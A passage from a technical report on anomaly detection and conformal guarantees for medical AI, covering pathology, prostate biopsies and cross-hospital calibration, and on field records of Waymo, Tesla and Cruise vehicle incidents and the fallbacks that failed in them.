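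Far anomalies were sometimes harder to detect than near ones. In the surgical test, ViM's AUROC was 0.811 for the near group but 0.553 for the far group, which contained bowel polyps and eye operations. The classifier has a "no instrument" class and assigned many polyp images to it with high confidence. That label may well be correct, even though polyp images are outside what a gallbladder program is meant to handle.

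### Slides of whole tumours

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, tested a detector called ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five collections. ZIO needs no training of its own. It uses an existing pathology model that turns both slides and text into vectors in the same space. For each normal diagnosis $c$, it takes the vector $v_c$ of one example slide and the average vector $t_c$ of phrases naming the diagnosis, then combines them:

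$$w_c = \text{norm}\left(\tfrac12 v_c + \tfrac12 t_c\right),$$

where "norm" rescales the result to length 1. A new slide is anomalous if its vector points in a different direction from every $w_c$.

In the main tests, the normal slides showed the two most common types of non-small-cell lung cancer.

| Anomalous slides | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Protein-marking stain | 0.9996 |
| Brain cancer | 0.99 |
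| Breast cancer, three collections | 0.95–0.96 |
| Cancer of the womb lining | 0.94 |
| Benign lung conditions, two groups | 0.97–0.98 |
| Rare lung cancers | 0.87 |

Kahya and colleagues classed womb cancer as a far anomaly and breast cancer as a near one, because breast tumours share the glandular structure of one of the lung cancers. In ZIO's results, however, womb cancer was slightly harder to detect, so how similar a pathologist considers two cancers does not reliably predict how hard they are for the detector to tell apart.

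Rare lung cancers gave the lowest score, an AUROC of 0.87, even though the test made them easier to detect than they would be in a single hospital. Their slides came from a different collection than the normal slides, so differences in laboratory colours and scanners could have helped the detector. If the scores of normal and anomalous slides follow bell curves of equal width, the detector would miss about half of the rare cancers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The benign slides also came from another collection, which may explain part of their high score.

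ZIO beat 40 other methods that used the same vectors. On rare lung cancers, Mahalanobis distance was the next best of the methods listed, scoring 0.80. The comparison may overstate ZIO's advantage somewhat, because most of the other methods need a trained classifier, and Kahya and colleagues supplied one by feeding the vectors to a network designed for images.

As in OpenMIBOOD, detectors that used features usually outperformed those that used confidence. For pancreatic cancers, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.91 and softmax confidence 0.81. But when the researchers represented each slide by its separate patches, Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.62 and softmax confidence to 0.64. The ranking of detectors can therefore depend on how slides are represented, even when the slides and the diagnostic task stay the same.

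ZIO can also work with very few examples. With seven rare brain cancers as the normal classes and 118 other types as anomalies, its AUROC was 0.93, and it missed 28% of the anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. Some of the cancers had only about a dozen slides, too few for most detectors to be tested this way.

### Ink on skin and squares on chest X-rays

Doctors sometimes mark skin with ink before photographing it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using about 25,000 images without ink, rulers or colour charts. They tested 40 detectors on images that contained them. Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

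To rule out other differences between the images as the cause, the researchers digitally recoloured the charts. They also added small squares to chest X-rays and retrained a heart classifier on images with a darkened heart, which changed the shade of square that resembled the heart. Across seven tests, most detectors did worse when the foreign object looked unlike the part of the image that the classifier uses.

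The features of normal skin images vary widely in the directions that respond to colour, so even a large change in those directions adds little to the Mahalanobis distance. This effect was stronger for feature-based methods than for confidence-based ones, which complicates the advice to prefer features for medical images. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the effect for several methods. Gutbrod and colleagues saw a similar effect with surgical smoke, which their detectors often missed when it drifted over parts of the image without instruments.

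Making a classifier more robust can also make a detector worse. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied networks trained on one collection of skin images, with additional training to remove differences between the features of that collection and those of a second one. Engineers use this technique to make a classifier ignore differences between clinics. Mahalanobis distance then had an AUROC of about 0.40 for recognising the second collection. In all 13 networks, the unfamiliar images typically lay closer to the training data than new images from the original source did. A classifier trained with labels could still tell the collections apart, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81, so the features still contained the information. This is an extreme case because the training worked directly against the detector, but a hospital that buys a "scanner-independent" classifier should not assume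 that its features will reveal a new scanner.

Models that combine images and text still do not reliably detect anomalous images of skin. *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.91 on patches of bowel tissue but only 0.73 on the skin dataset Skin40.

### A statistical guarantee for prostate biopsies

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) applied a conformal guarantee to a system that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. Most of the biopsies came from a screening trial in Stockholm. They trained the system on 6,951 biopsies and used another 837 for calibration.

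For each new biopsy, the method tests the labels "benign" and "cancer" separately. It calculates the share of benign calibration biopsies that the system scored as less benign than the new one, and rules out "benign" if that share is at most 0.1%. It then tests "cancer" the same way, using the cancer calibration biopsies. If exactly one label remains, the system reports it. If both or neither remain, a pathologist decides. Because each label has its own calibration examples, the error limit holds for cancers considered on their own, so many easy benign biopsies cannot offset missed cancers.

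The first test used 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners. On its own, the system misread 14 of them, including ten cancers that it called benign. With the conformal method, it made one error, a missed cancer, and sent 175 biopsies (22%) to a pathologist.

Olsson and colleagues describe this as 99.9% confidence, but their calibration set of 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers is too small for that figure. The usual conformal p-values cannot fall below 1/472 for benign and 1/367 for cancer. Both are above 0.1%, so the method could never rule out either label and would flag every biopsy. The paper describes its p-value as a plain proportion, which can be zero. The method then rules out "cancer" when a biopsy looks less like cancer than all 366 calibration cancers. By the rank argument, this happens to one cancer in 367 on average, or 0.27%. The test contained 354 cancers, so about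 one miss was expected, and one occurred.

The result therefore supports an average miss rate of roughly 0.3% for cancers. Even if the biopsies were independent, a single calibration set of this size would have a one in 20 chance of giving a true miss rate above 0.8%. They are not independent, because they came from 123 men and samples from the same prostate resemble each other, much as successive video frames do. A valid 99.9% level would need at least 999 calibration examples of each label.

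Grading the cancers was harder. At 80% confidence, the method's error rate was 18%, within the permitted 20%, but only 37% of cancers received a single, correct grade. Some of this uncertainty reflects real disagreement among pathologists about grades. On 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the method's sets of possible grades contained 83% of the specialists' individual votes.

### Unfamiliar tissue and unfamiliar scanners

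Olsson and colleagues also collected 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns, including harmless conditions that mimic cancer and unusual types of cancer. The system alone misread 44 of them. The conformal method made only three errors, mainly because it flagged 143 biopsies (80%) instead of giving a definite answer. The paper reports an error rate of 2%, which includes the flagged biopsies in the denominator. Among the 36 definite answers, the error rate was 8%, so a clinic that trusted unflagged answers on such tissue would have faced an error rate far above the nominal 0.1%.

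A change of scanner broke the guarantee. The researchers scanned 449 slides on two machines. When they trained the system on images from one machine and tested it on images from the other, the error rate exceeded the permitted rate at every level. The guarantee held when both sets of images came from the same machine, so the change of scanner caused the failure, not the slides. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other hospital laboratories, in Stockholm and in Stavanger, Norway.

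A statistical test comparing new results with the calibration set could detect these problems quickly. It needed 49 biopsies for the new scanner alone, and 10 and 12 for the two outside laboratories. Such a test can prompt a hospital to recalibrate, but the first few dozen patients will already have received their results.

### Calibration in one hospital, patients in another

Later studies have found the same failure in other specialties, sometimes on a far larger scale. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease from patient records. It measured coverage, the share of patients for whom the model's set of possible answers contains the true one. The target was 90%, but coverage fell from 97% on data from the original source to between 22% and 25% on records from another population.

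*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each diagnosis is can make coverage fail, even if the scanners are identical. A driver-warning system can miss more dangers in a city with more pedestrians for the same reason. Calibrating each diagnosis separately, as Olsson and colleagues did, prevents this particular failure.

A good average across hospitals can also hide bad results within them. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 hospitals to predict which patients would die in hospital. The study calibrated on some hospitals and tested on others. Because hospitals record different measurements, it tried calibrating separately for patients with and without a particular measurement. For one model, this cut the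 gap between actual and intended coverage in the worse-served group from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points. Grouping patients by predicted risk cut it further, to 1.4 points.

When You and colleagues examined each hospital separately, however, the benefit of grouping by recorded measurements shrank for all three of their models and became a loss for one. Much of the apparent improvement had come from errors that cancelled out when the hospitals were pooled. If one hospital has 84% coverage and another of equal size has 96%, the pooled coverage is 90%, but patients in the first hospital have less protection than that figure suggests. A manufacturer that validates a product at many sites should therefore report results for each site.

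Even a single hospital may be too broad a group to calibrate on. In a second experiment, You and colleagues calibrated on one care unit of a hospital and tested on another. With ordinary calibration, the worst-group gap ranged from 5.8 to 8.3 points, compared with 2.9 to 4.0 points between hospitals. The gap may be larger partly because each calibration set came from one care unit, whereas each set in the first experiment drew on about eight hospitals.

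The most dependable remedy is to collect a new calibration set at each site where the system will be used, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* recommends. A guarantee about the diagnosis requires local cases with confirmed diagnoses, while a guarantee on false alarms requires only local images known to be normal.

*Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review about brain networks, proposes an alternative that gives more weight to calibration cases resembling the new hospital's patients. The weight is

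$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how common such a case is in the two places. Estimating it needs only unlabelled cases from the new hospital. But if the new scanner produces images unlike any in the calibration set, the denominator is zero for the new images, and no weighting of the old ones can represent them. The weights also do not help if the same image implies a different diagnosis in the new population.

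### The absence of worst-case certificates

Almost none of this research uses worst-case certificates. None of the 24 methods in OpenMIBOOD, the 40 that Anthony and colleagues tested, or the 40 compared with ZIO has one. The image results for GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO come from everyday photographs, digits and letters, so they give little indication of the guaranteed AUROC a medical detector could reach.

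The radius of a certificate for a diseased scan must stay below the contrast of the faintest lesion that the detector is meant to catch. Suppose a lesion changes no pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A certificate with a radius of 0.01 would guarantee that the detector flags every image that differs from the diseased scan by at most 0.01 at each pixel. Those images include the same patient's scan without the lesion, so the detector would raise a false alarm on a healthy image. Certificates might work better for detecting images of the wrong body part or grossly damaged images, since these are far from any normal scan.

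### Whether an unfamiliar image is a misread one

Unfamiliar images matter in a clinic mainly because the system may misdiagnose them. Olsson and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the system's errors on flagged and unflagged biopsies. The figures for flagged biopsies rely on the very likely assumption that the errors remaining under the conformal method were also made by the system alone.

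| Biopsies | Flagged | Misread among the flagged | Misread among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tissue, 794 | 175 | 13 (7%) | 1 of 619 (0.2%) |
| Rare tissue patterns, 179 | 143 | 41 (29%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |

The system was about 46 times as likely to misread a biopsy of ordinary tissue if the method flagged it, but it still read 93% of the flagged biopsies correctly. The link between flags and errors varied greatly by tissue type. The method flagged all 36 cases of adenosis, a harmless condition, and the system had misread 16 of them. The method also flagged all 21 cases of basal cell hyperplasia, but the system had misread only one. The method failed to flag two of six biopsies containing Cowper's glands, small normal glands that the system mistook for cancer.

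These flags indicate ambiguity more than unfamiliarity. The method uses only the system's predicted probability of cancer and flags biopsies whose probability falls in a middle range, so it misses unusual tissue that the system confidently misclassifies. In theory, it can signal a very unusual biopsy by ruling out both labels, but it did so for none of the 179 rare ones. Confident errors also went unflagged in the kidney study, where two models gave nearly every patient in the new population a single definite answer, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

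Detecting errors and detecting novelty seem to require different scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on ordinary photographs. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding wrong answers on familiar images, while other scores were often better at detecting unfamiliar images. They cite a medical benchmark in which, similarly, no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure, although feature-based scores did best in OpenMIBOOD. A clinic could therefore run one score to detect errors and another to detect unfamiliar images.

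The link between novelty and error also depends on how broad the labels are. A program that must choose among nine retinal diseases will always misdiagnose a tenth disease. The prostate system only labels biopsies "benign" or "cancer", so it can correctly label a type of cancer that was very rare in its training data. It correctly identified all 13 biopsies of foamy gland cancer, a rare type, as cancer, and the conformal method sent four of them to a pathologist.

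## Field records from driverless vehicles and diagnostic systems

Researchers choose the anomalous inputs in an experiment, but nobody labels the inputs in everyday use, so the evidence comes from recall notices, filings to regulators and clinical papers, often after something has gone wrong. A certificate for a detector bears only on whether the system detected an unusual input. Each case also raises the separate questions of whether the input was in fact unusual, what the fallback was, and whether the fallback helped.

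Most of the recent vehicle records concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes Waymo as the clear market leader and cites federal data showing that its crashes per million miles are falling. Its failures are therefore exceptions in a large operation that is fairly safe by most measures.

### The San Francisco power cut

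On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits at the junction for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

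Over the eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch it. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, because the power cut also caused traffic jams. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and at most 829 cars can have made them.

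A dark traffic signal is unusual, but Waymo had foreseen it. Its cars detected the dark signals, and their fallback was to ask a person for confirmation and wait, which was often unnecessary. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and explains that the company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Many of the requests were probably like the flags that black ceilings would set off in a robot trained under white ones, in that the scene was unfamiliar but the car's plan was sound.

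The waiting did harm, however. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. One city transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because cars already stuck at junctions stayed there.

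These counts are probably too low, because city staff put their duties ahead of paperwork. The two filings also disagree on how often first responders moved a car themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city had documented at least four.

### Correlated anomalies

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. That can be plenty if the vehicles need help independently of each other, but far too few if one cause makes many of them need it at once.

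If each vehicle independently needs an agent 1% of the time, an average of 30 vehicles need one at any moment, with a standard deviation of 5.4, and demand would practically never exceed 70 agents. If a power cut then raises the share to 10% among 829 vehicles and leaves the others at 1%, the expected demand becomes 83 plus 22, or 105, and at least 35 cars have to wait. The percentages are invented, but Waymo describes the same mechanism. The anomalies are correlated, meaning that one cause produces many of them at once.

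Such an event barely changes an average error rate. If the power cut lasted six hours, it would raise the fleet's yearly average from 1% to about 1.002%. A conformal guarantee limits only the average rate, so it could hold for the whole year despite the evening of 20 December. A manufacturer that relies on remote agents therefore also needs a limit on how many vehicles will request help in the same few minutes, which ordinary conformal methods do not provide.

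A waiting car can also lengthen the queue, because it blocks the street and the cars behind it may then stop and need help too. According to a legal scholar's analysis from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis were blocking others, and an agent might have had to release them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic signals. The same event created the unusual input and weakened the fallback by disrupting the link to the people who were meant to deal with it. An earthquake would do this on a larger scale. Engineers who multiply the probability of an anomaly by the probability that the fallback fails assume that the two are independent.

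Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of flags. An internal alarm now goes off when requests about dark signals surge, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that a Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars would then not need to contact remote assistance at dark lights at all. This shortens the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where, according to Waymo's own account, police officers may be directing traffic by hand.

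### School buses and a wrong answer

One of Waymo's recalls concerns school buses, which its cars meet every school day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles. Cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but then drove on before the lights had gone off.

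The cause was a conflict between two rules. Waymo also programs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior, and some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved. An anomaly detector would have had no basis for flagging these buses, because the buses had not changed. Software updates can also invalidate certificates, because a threshold calibrated under one release carries no guarantee under the next if the new software scores the same scenes differently.

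Waymo's own monitoring found the first event, on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. Its file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, then contained a single incident, taken from a media report. Waymo later counted 12 citations and no collisions, and had updated every car by 17 November.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger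 cars also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

In this case the car detected its own uncertainty and switched to a safe fallback, but the remote agent gave the wrong answer. A safety case has to account for errors by both the detector and the agents. If a detector catches 99% of the situations in which a car would otherwise pass a bus illegally, and agents answer correctly 95% of the time, together they prevent 94% of them. Certifying the detector at 99.9% would raise that figure by less than one percentage point.

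Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about the remote staff who advise their vehicles. It reports that every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but that the Austin case casts doubt on this.

In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the number of citations can also fall for other reasons, because someone has to see a violation and pursue it.

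### Floods, closed lanes and a hidden officer

The flood recall of May 2026 is the clearest case of a detector that worked and a fallback that was too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that, on faster roads, may slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane they may be unable to cross. On 20 April an empty car did this on a road with a 40 mph limit. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from a creek in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away. Crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April.

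Slowing down is a reasonable response to most things a car is unsure about, because it gains time and rarely causes harm, but it is useless for deep water. Waymo's interim solution was to narrow the operational design domain without changing the detector or the response. It changed the maps and kept cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is likely.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix, Arizona, in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says that in these incidents the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given more weight to avoiding another hazard. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and all of them had received new software by 29 June.

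The 13 events happened on only three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with identical software that meet the same row of cones tend to make the same mistake, so the 13 events provide far less evidence than 13 independent observations would. The method that needs 59 independent recorded failures to bound the miss rate at 5% with 95% confidence would therefore need records from closer to 59 separate closures.

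The new software did not solve the problem either. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to an account of Waymo's later recall filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo restricted where its cars could drive on 6 November, but three more entered closed freeway lanes on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo was also restricting freeway driving in its other markets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events.

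A second recall that month followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When they had passed, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The software had not kept the instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November.

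As with a frozen camera, a detector that scores each frame separately would probably not have helped, because the danger lay in something the camera had recorded a few seconds earlier.

### Tesla in poor visibility and the Cruise collision

Tesla's driver assistance relies on a different fallback, the driver. NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas in October 2024 after four crashes in which a car using the system that Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

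These conditions degrade the input of every camera that faces them, though none is rare. The second of the four questions in the investigation's opening document is whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. The value of the fallback depends on the answer, because drivers warned several seconds before a hazard may be able to act, but a warning just before impact leaves them no time. A detector therefore needs a bound on its delay as well as on its misses.

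In the most serious older case, a fallback response caused injury. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the event as a collision from the side, so the car pulled over as programmed, dragging the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). The recall, which Cruise reported to NHTSA that November, covered 950 vehicles and changed the response so that the car would stay where it was after such a collision.

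| Case | Was the input unusual? | Did the system notice? | Fallback | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, December 2025 | Yes, though foreseen | Yes | Wait for a remote agent | Only while there were enough agents |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | No | Yes | Stop | No, some cars moved off too soon |
| Austin bus, January 2026 | No | Yes | Stop and ask | No, the agent answered wrongly |
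| Flooded road, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Slow down | No |
| Closed freeway lanes, 2026 | Somewhat | Not always | Often none | No |
| Police officer, May 2026 | Somewhat | Yes | Stop | Only while the officer was visible |
| Tesla crashes | Somewhat | The question under investigation | Human driver | Not in these four crashes |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Yes | Partly, it misjudged the collision | Pull over | No, it made the injury worse |

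A better anomaly detector would clearly have helped in only some of the closed-lane events, and perhaps in the Tesla crashes. In most of the other cases, the system detected a need for caution and the failure came later. This doesn't show that detection is nearly solved, because the records over-represent cases with a visible consequence. Anomalies that a car fails to detect but drives past safely seldom reach a regulator.

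### Photographs that a screening program cannot grade

Programs that look for diabetic eye disease usually check whether a photograph is good enough before they grade it. This check is an anomaly detector. If the photograph fails, the program gives no result and the patient sees a specialist.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on a Google system used in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and poor lighting spoils retinal photographs. Nurses complained that they could read some of the rejected images themselves.

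At first, the rules required a referral to an eye specialist for any patient whose image the system could not grade. Some patients faced a long journey and time off work even though they had shown no sign of disease, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers then changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. The detector stayed the same, but a specialist could now resolve a false alarm in a few minutes, without the patient losing a day of work.

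*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a far lower figure, from the trial that led to the first US authorisation of a device that diagnoses eye disease without a doctor. The device, IDx-DR, gave no result for 33 (3.9%) of the 852 participants who had a usable reference diagnosis. Operators could retake poor photographs and widen the pupils with eye drops, which about a quarter of participants needed.

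The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts images and the other counts people. If the Thai failures had been independent and both eyes had to pass, 38% of patients would have been affected. The failures were surely not independent, since a badly lit room affects the images of both eyes and those of every other patient that day. Bad lighting, like the power cut, produces correlated anomalies, and here the limited resource is the specialists at the nearest hospital.

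About a quarter of the participants with a result had disease that called for a referral. If the same was true of the 33 (3.9%) without one, referring them all would send about 25 people to a specialist unnecessarily, on top of the roughly 60 healthy participants whom the device wrongly classified as diseased. The published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% exclude the 33 participants without a result.

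Both studies measure how often the quality check rejects an image, but not how often it accepts one that the program then misreads because the subject was not in its training data. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a disease missing from that data, for example, would pass the check.

### Monitoring deployed medical AI for shifts

Hospitals can also monitor the stream of inputs for changes, which is easier than judging each image. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested three monitoring methods on chest X-rays from the period when COVID-19 arrived, and on artificial changes. The study found that tracking a model's accuracy alone was a poor way to detect changes in the images. How quickly the other methods detected changes depended heavily on the number of images and on which patient characteristics had shifted.

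*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 inpatients from seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitors do not need confirmed outcomes, which arrive late. They detected shifts between types of hospital and between groups of patients, and retraining the model when a monitor detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic. Both studies replayed archived data, so they do not show whether hospital staff would have acted on the warnings.

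Detecting a small change in the rate of flags requires a large sample. The department in the earlier example processes 200 X-rays a day and gets about ten false alarms, with a standard deviation of about three. If a scanner fault doubles the rate, the department sees about 20 flags on the first day and will notice. If instead a new disease appears in one image out of 200 and the detector flags every case, the daily average rises from 10 to just under 11. The total would then take about three months to rise three standard deviations above its normal level. Monitoring the stream therefore works well for detecting faults and new equipment, but poorly for detecting a rare disease.

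Balachandran proved that a new disease and a harmless change can produce identical unlabelled scores, so someone has to examine the images to find out what caused a signal.

### A short drug list in Utah

A pilot in Utah limits which treatments an AI can prescribe instead of relying on it to recognise unfamiliar cases. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 with the state's approval.

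A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The short list restricts the AI's outputs, much as a narrow operational design domain restricts the conditions in which a vehicle drives itself. A patient with a rare skin disease may still get a cream for acne, and the delay in diagnosis could be serious, but the AI cannot prescribe a drug with dangerous effects on the whole body. This limit does not depend on a certificate for the detector, because it holds for every input, including those nobody anticipated.

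The staged review supports only modest statistical claims. If physicians find no wrong prescription among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the limit is 0.6%. These limits hold only if physicians recognise every error and later patients resemble the early ones. A condition that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of being absent from the first 500.

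### What is missing from the records

Field records contain anomalies that few designers would have thought to simulate, such as an officer disappearing behind crossing traffic, a car driving between two cones, or a clinic with no room dark enough for its camera. Engineers can turn each of these into a scenario for closed-loop simulation, but the records are a poor basis for estimating how well a detector performs.

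Field records seldom describe the training data. Waymo's recall report does not mention training, so we cannot tell whether the flooded road was outside what the software had learned, or well within it and the software still chose a bad response. "Unusual" in the table above therefore means judged unusual in the world, not in the model's training data. The companies also write the recall reports themselves, and a phrase such as "failing to recognize the construction zone" may cover several different technical faults.

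Field records also usually omit the number of opportunities to fail. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, its cars drove about 20 million miles between the first and the last of the 13 construction events, or about 1.6 million miles per event. But most of those miles were not near a closed freeway lane, and the published figures don't show how many closures the cars met. The failure rate would be 0.1% if they met 13,000 in that time and 10% if they met 130. Waymo's chief safety officer, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), cites 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. That comparison is relevant to the cars' overall safety, but it doesn't measure how often they misjudge a school bus.

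The estimated rate of a rare event is very uncertain even when the denominator, such as miles driven, is known. Cruise estimated in its recall report that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If a fleet has had exactly one such event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times that rate.

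Companies hold some of the missing numbers but often do not publish them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when California officials first asked how many cars had stalled in the power cut, Waymo's representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets. The company released the total three weeks later, but San Francisco still lacks the location and length of each stop. In a 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office complains that companies have also disclosed little about how often their vehicles need remote guidance. Public data in medicine are at least as incomplete. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the US database of adverse events for AI devices and concluded that it is inadequate for judging their safety.

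Quiet misses are the hardest to count because the detector doesn't flag them and they usually have no visible consequences. The only direct way to estimate them is to have people examine a random sample of the inputs the detector accepted, much as Utah's weekly checks do for prescriptions. If reviewers find no anomaly among 300 such inputs, fewer than 1% of accepted inputs are anomalous, at 95% confidence. A hospital could review that many in an afternoon. A car company would need reviewers more reliable than the agent who looked at the school bus in Austin, and they would have to examine three million scenes to show that the rate is below one in a million.

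## What standards and regulators require

Companies publish few of the figures needed to judge a detector, so the measurements that regulators and standards bodies require are important. Standards, unlike regulations, are usually voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. None of the standards, laws and guidance described below calls for a mathematical certificate for a detector or sets a false-alarm or miss rate for unfamiliar inputs, but a manufacturer may still offer a certificate as evidence.

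### Voluntary standards for vehicles

Traditional car safety engineering deals mainly with faults, such as a broken brake sensor. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise although every component works as designed. A camera network that classifies a mattress as road is an example. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

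| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cyclist ahead in daylight | Low sun that blinds the front camera |
| Unknown | An odd shopfront that nobody considered | An officer hidden by crossing traffic, before the first collision of this kind |

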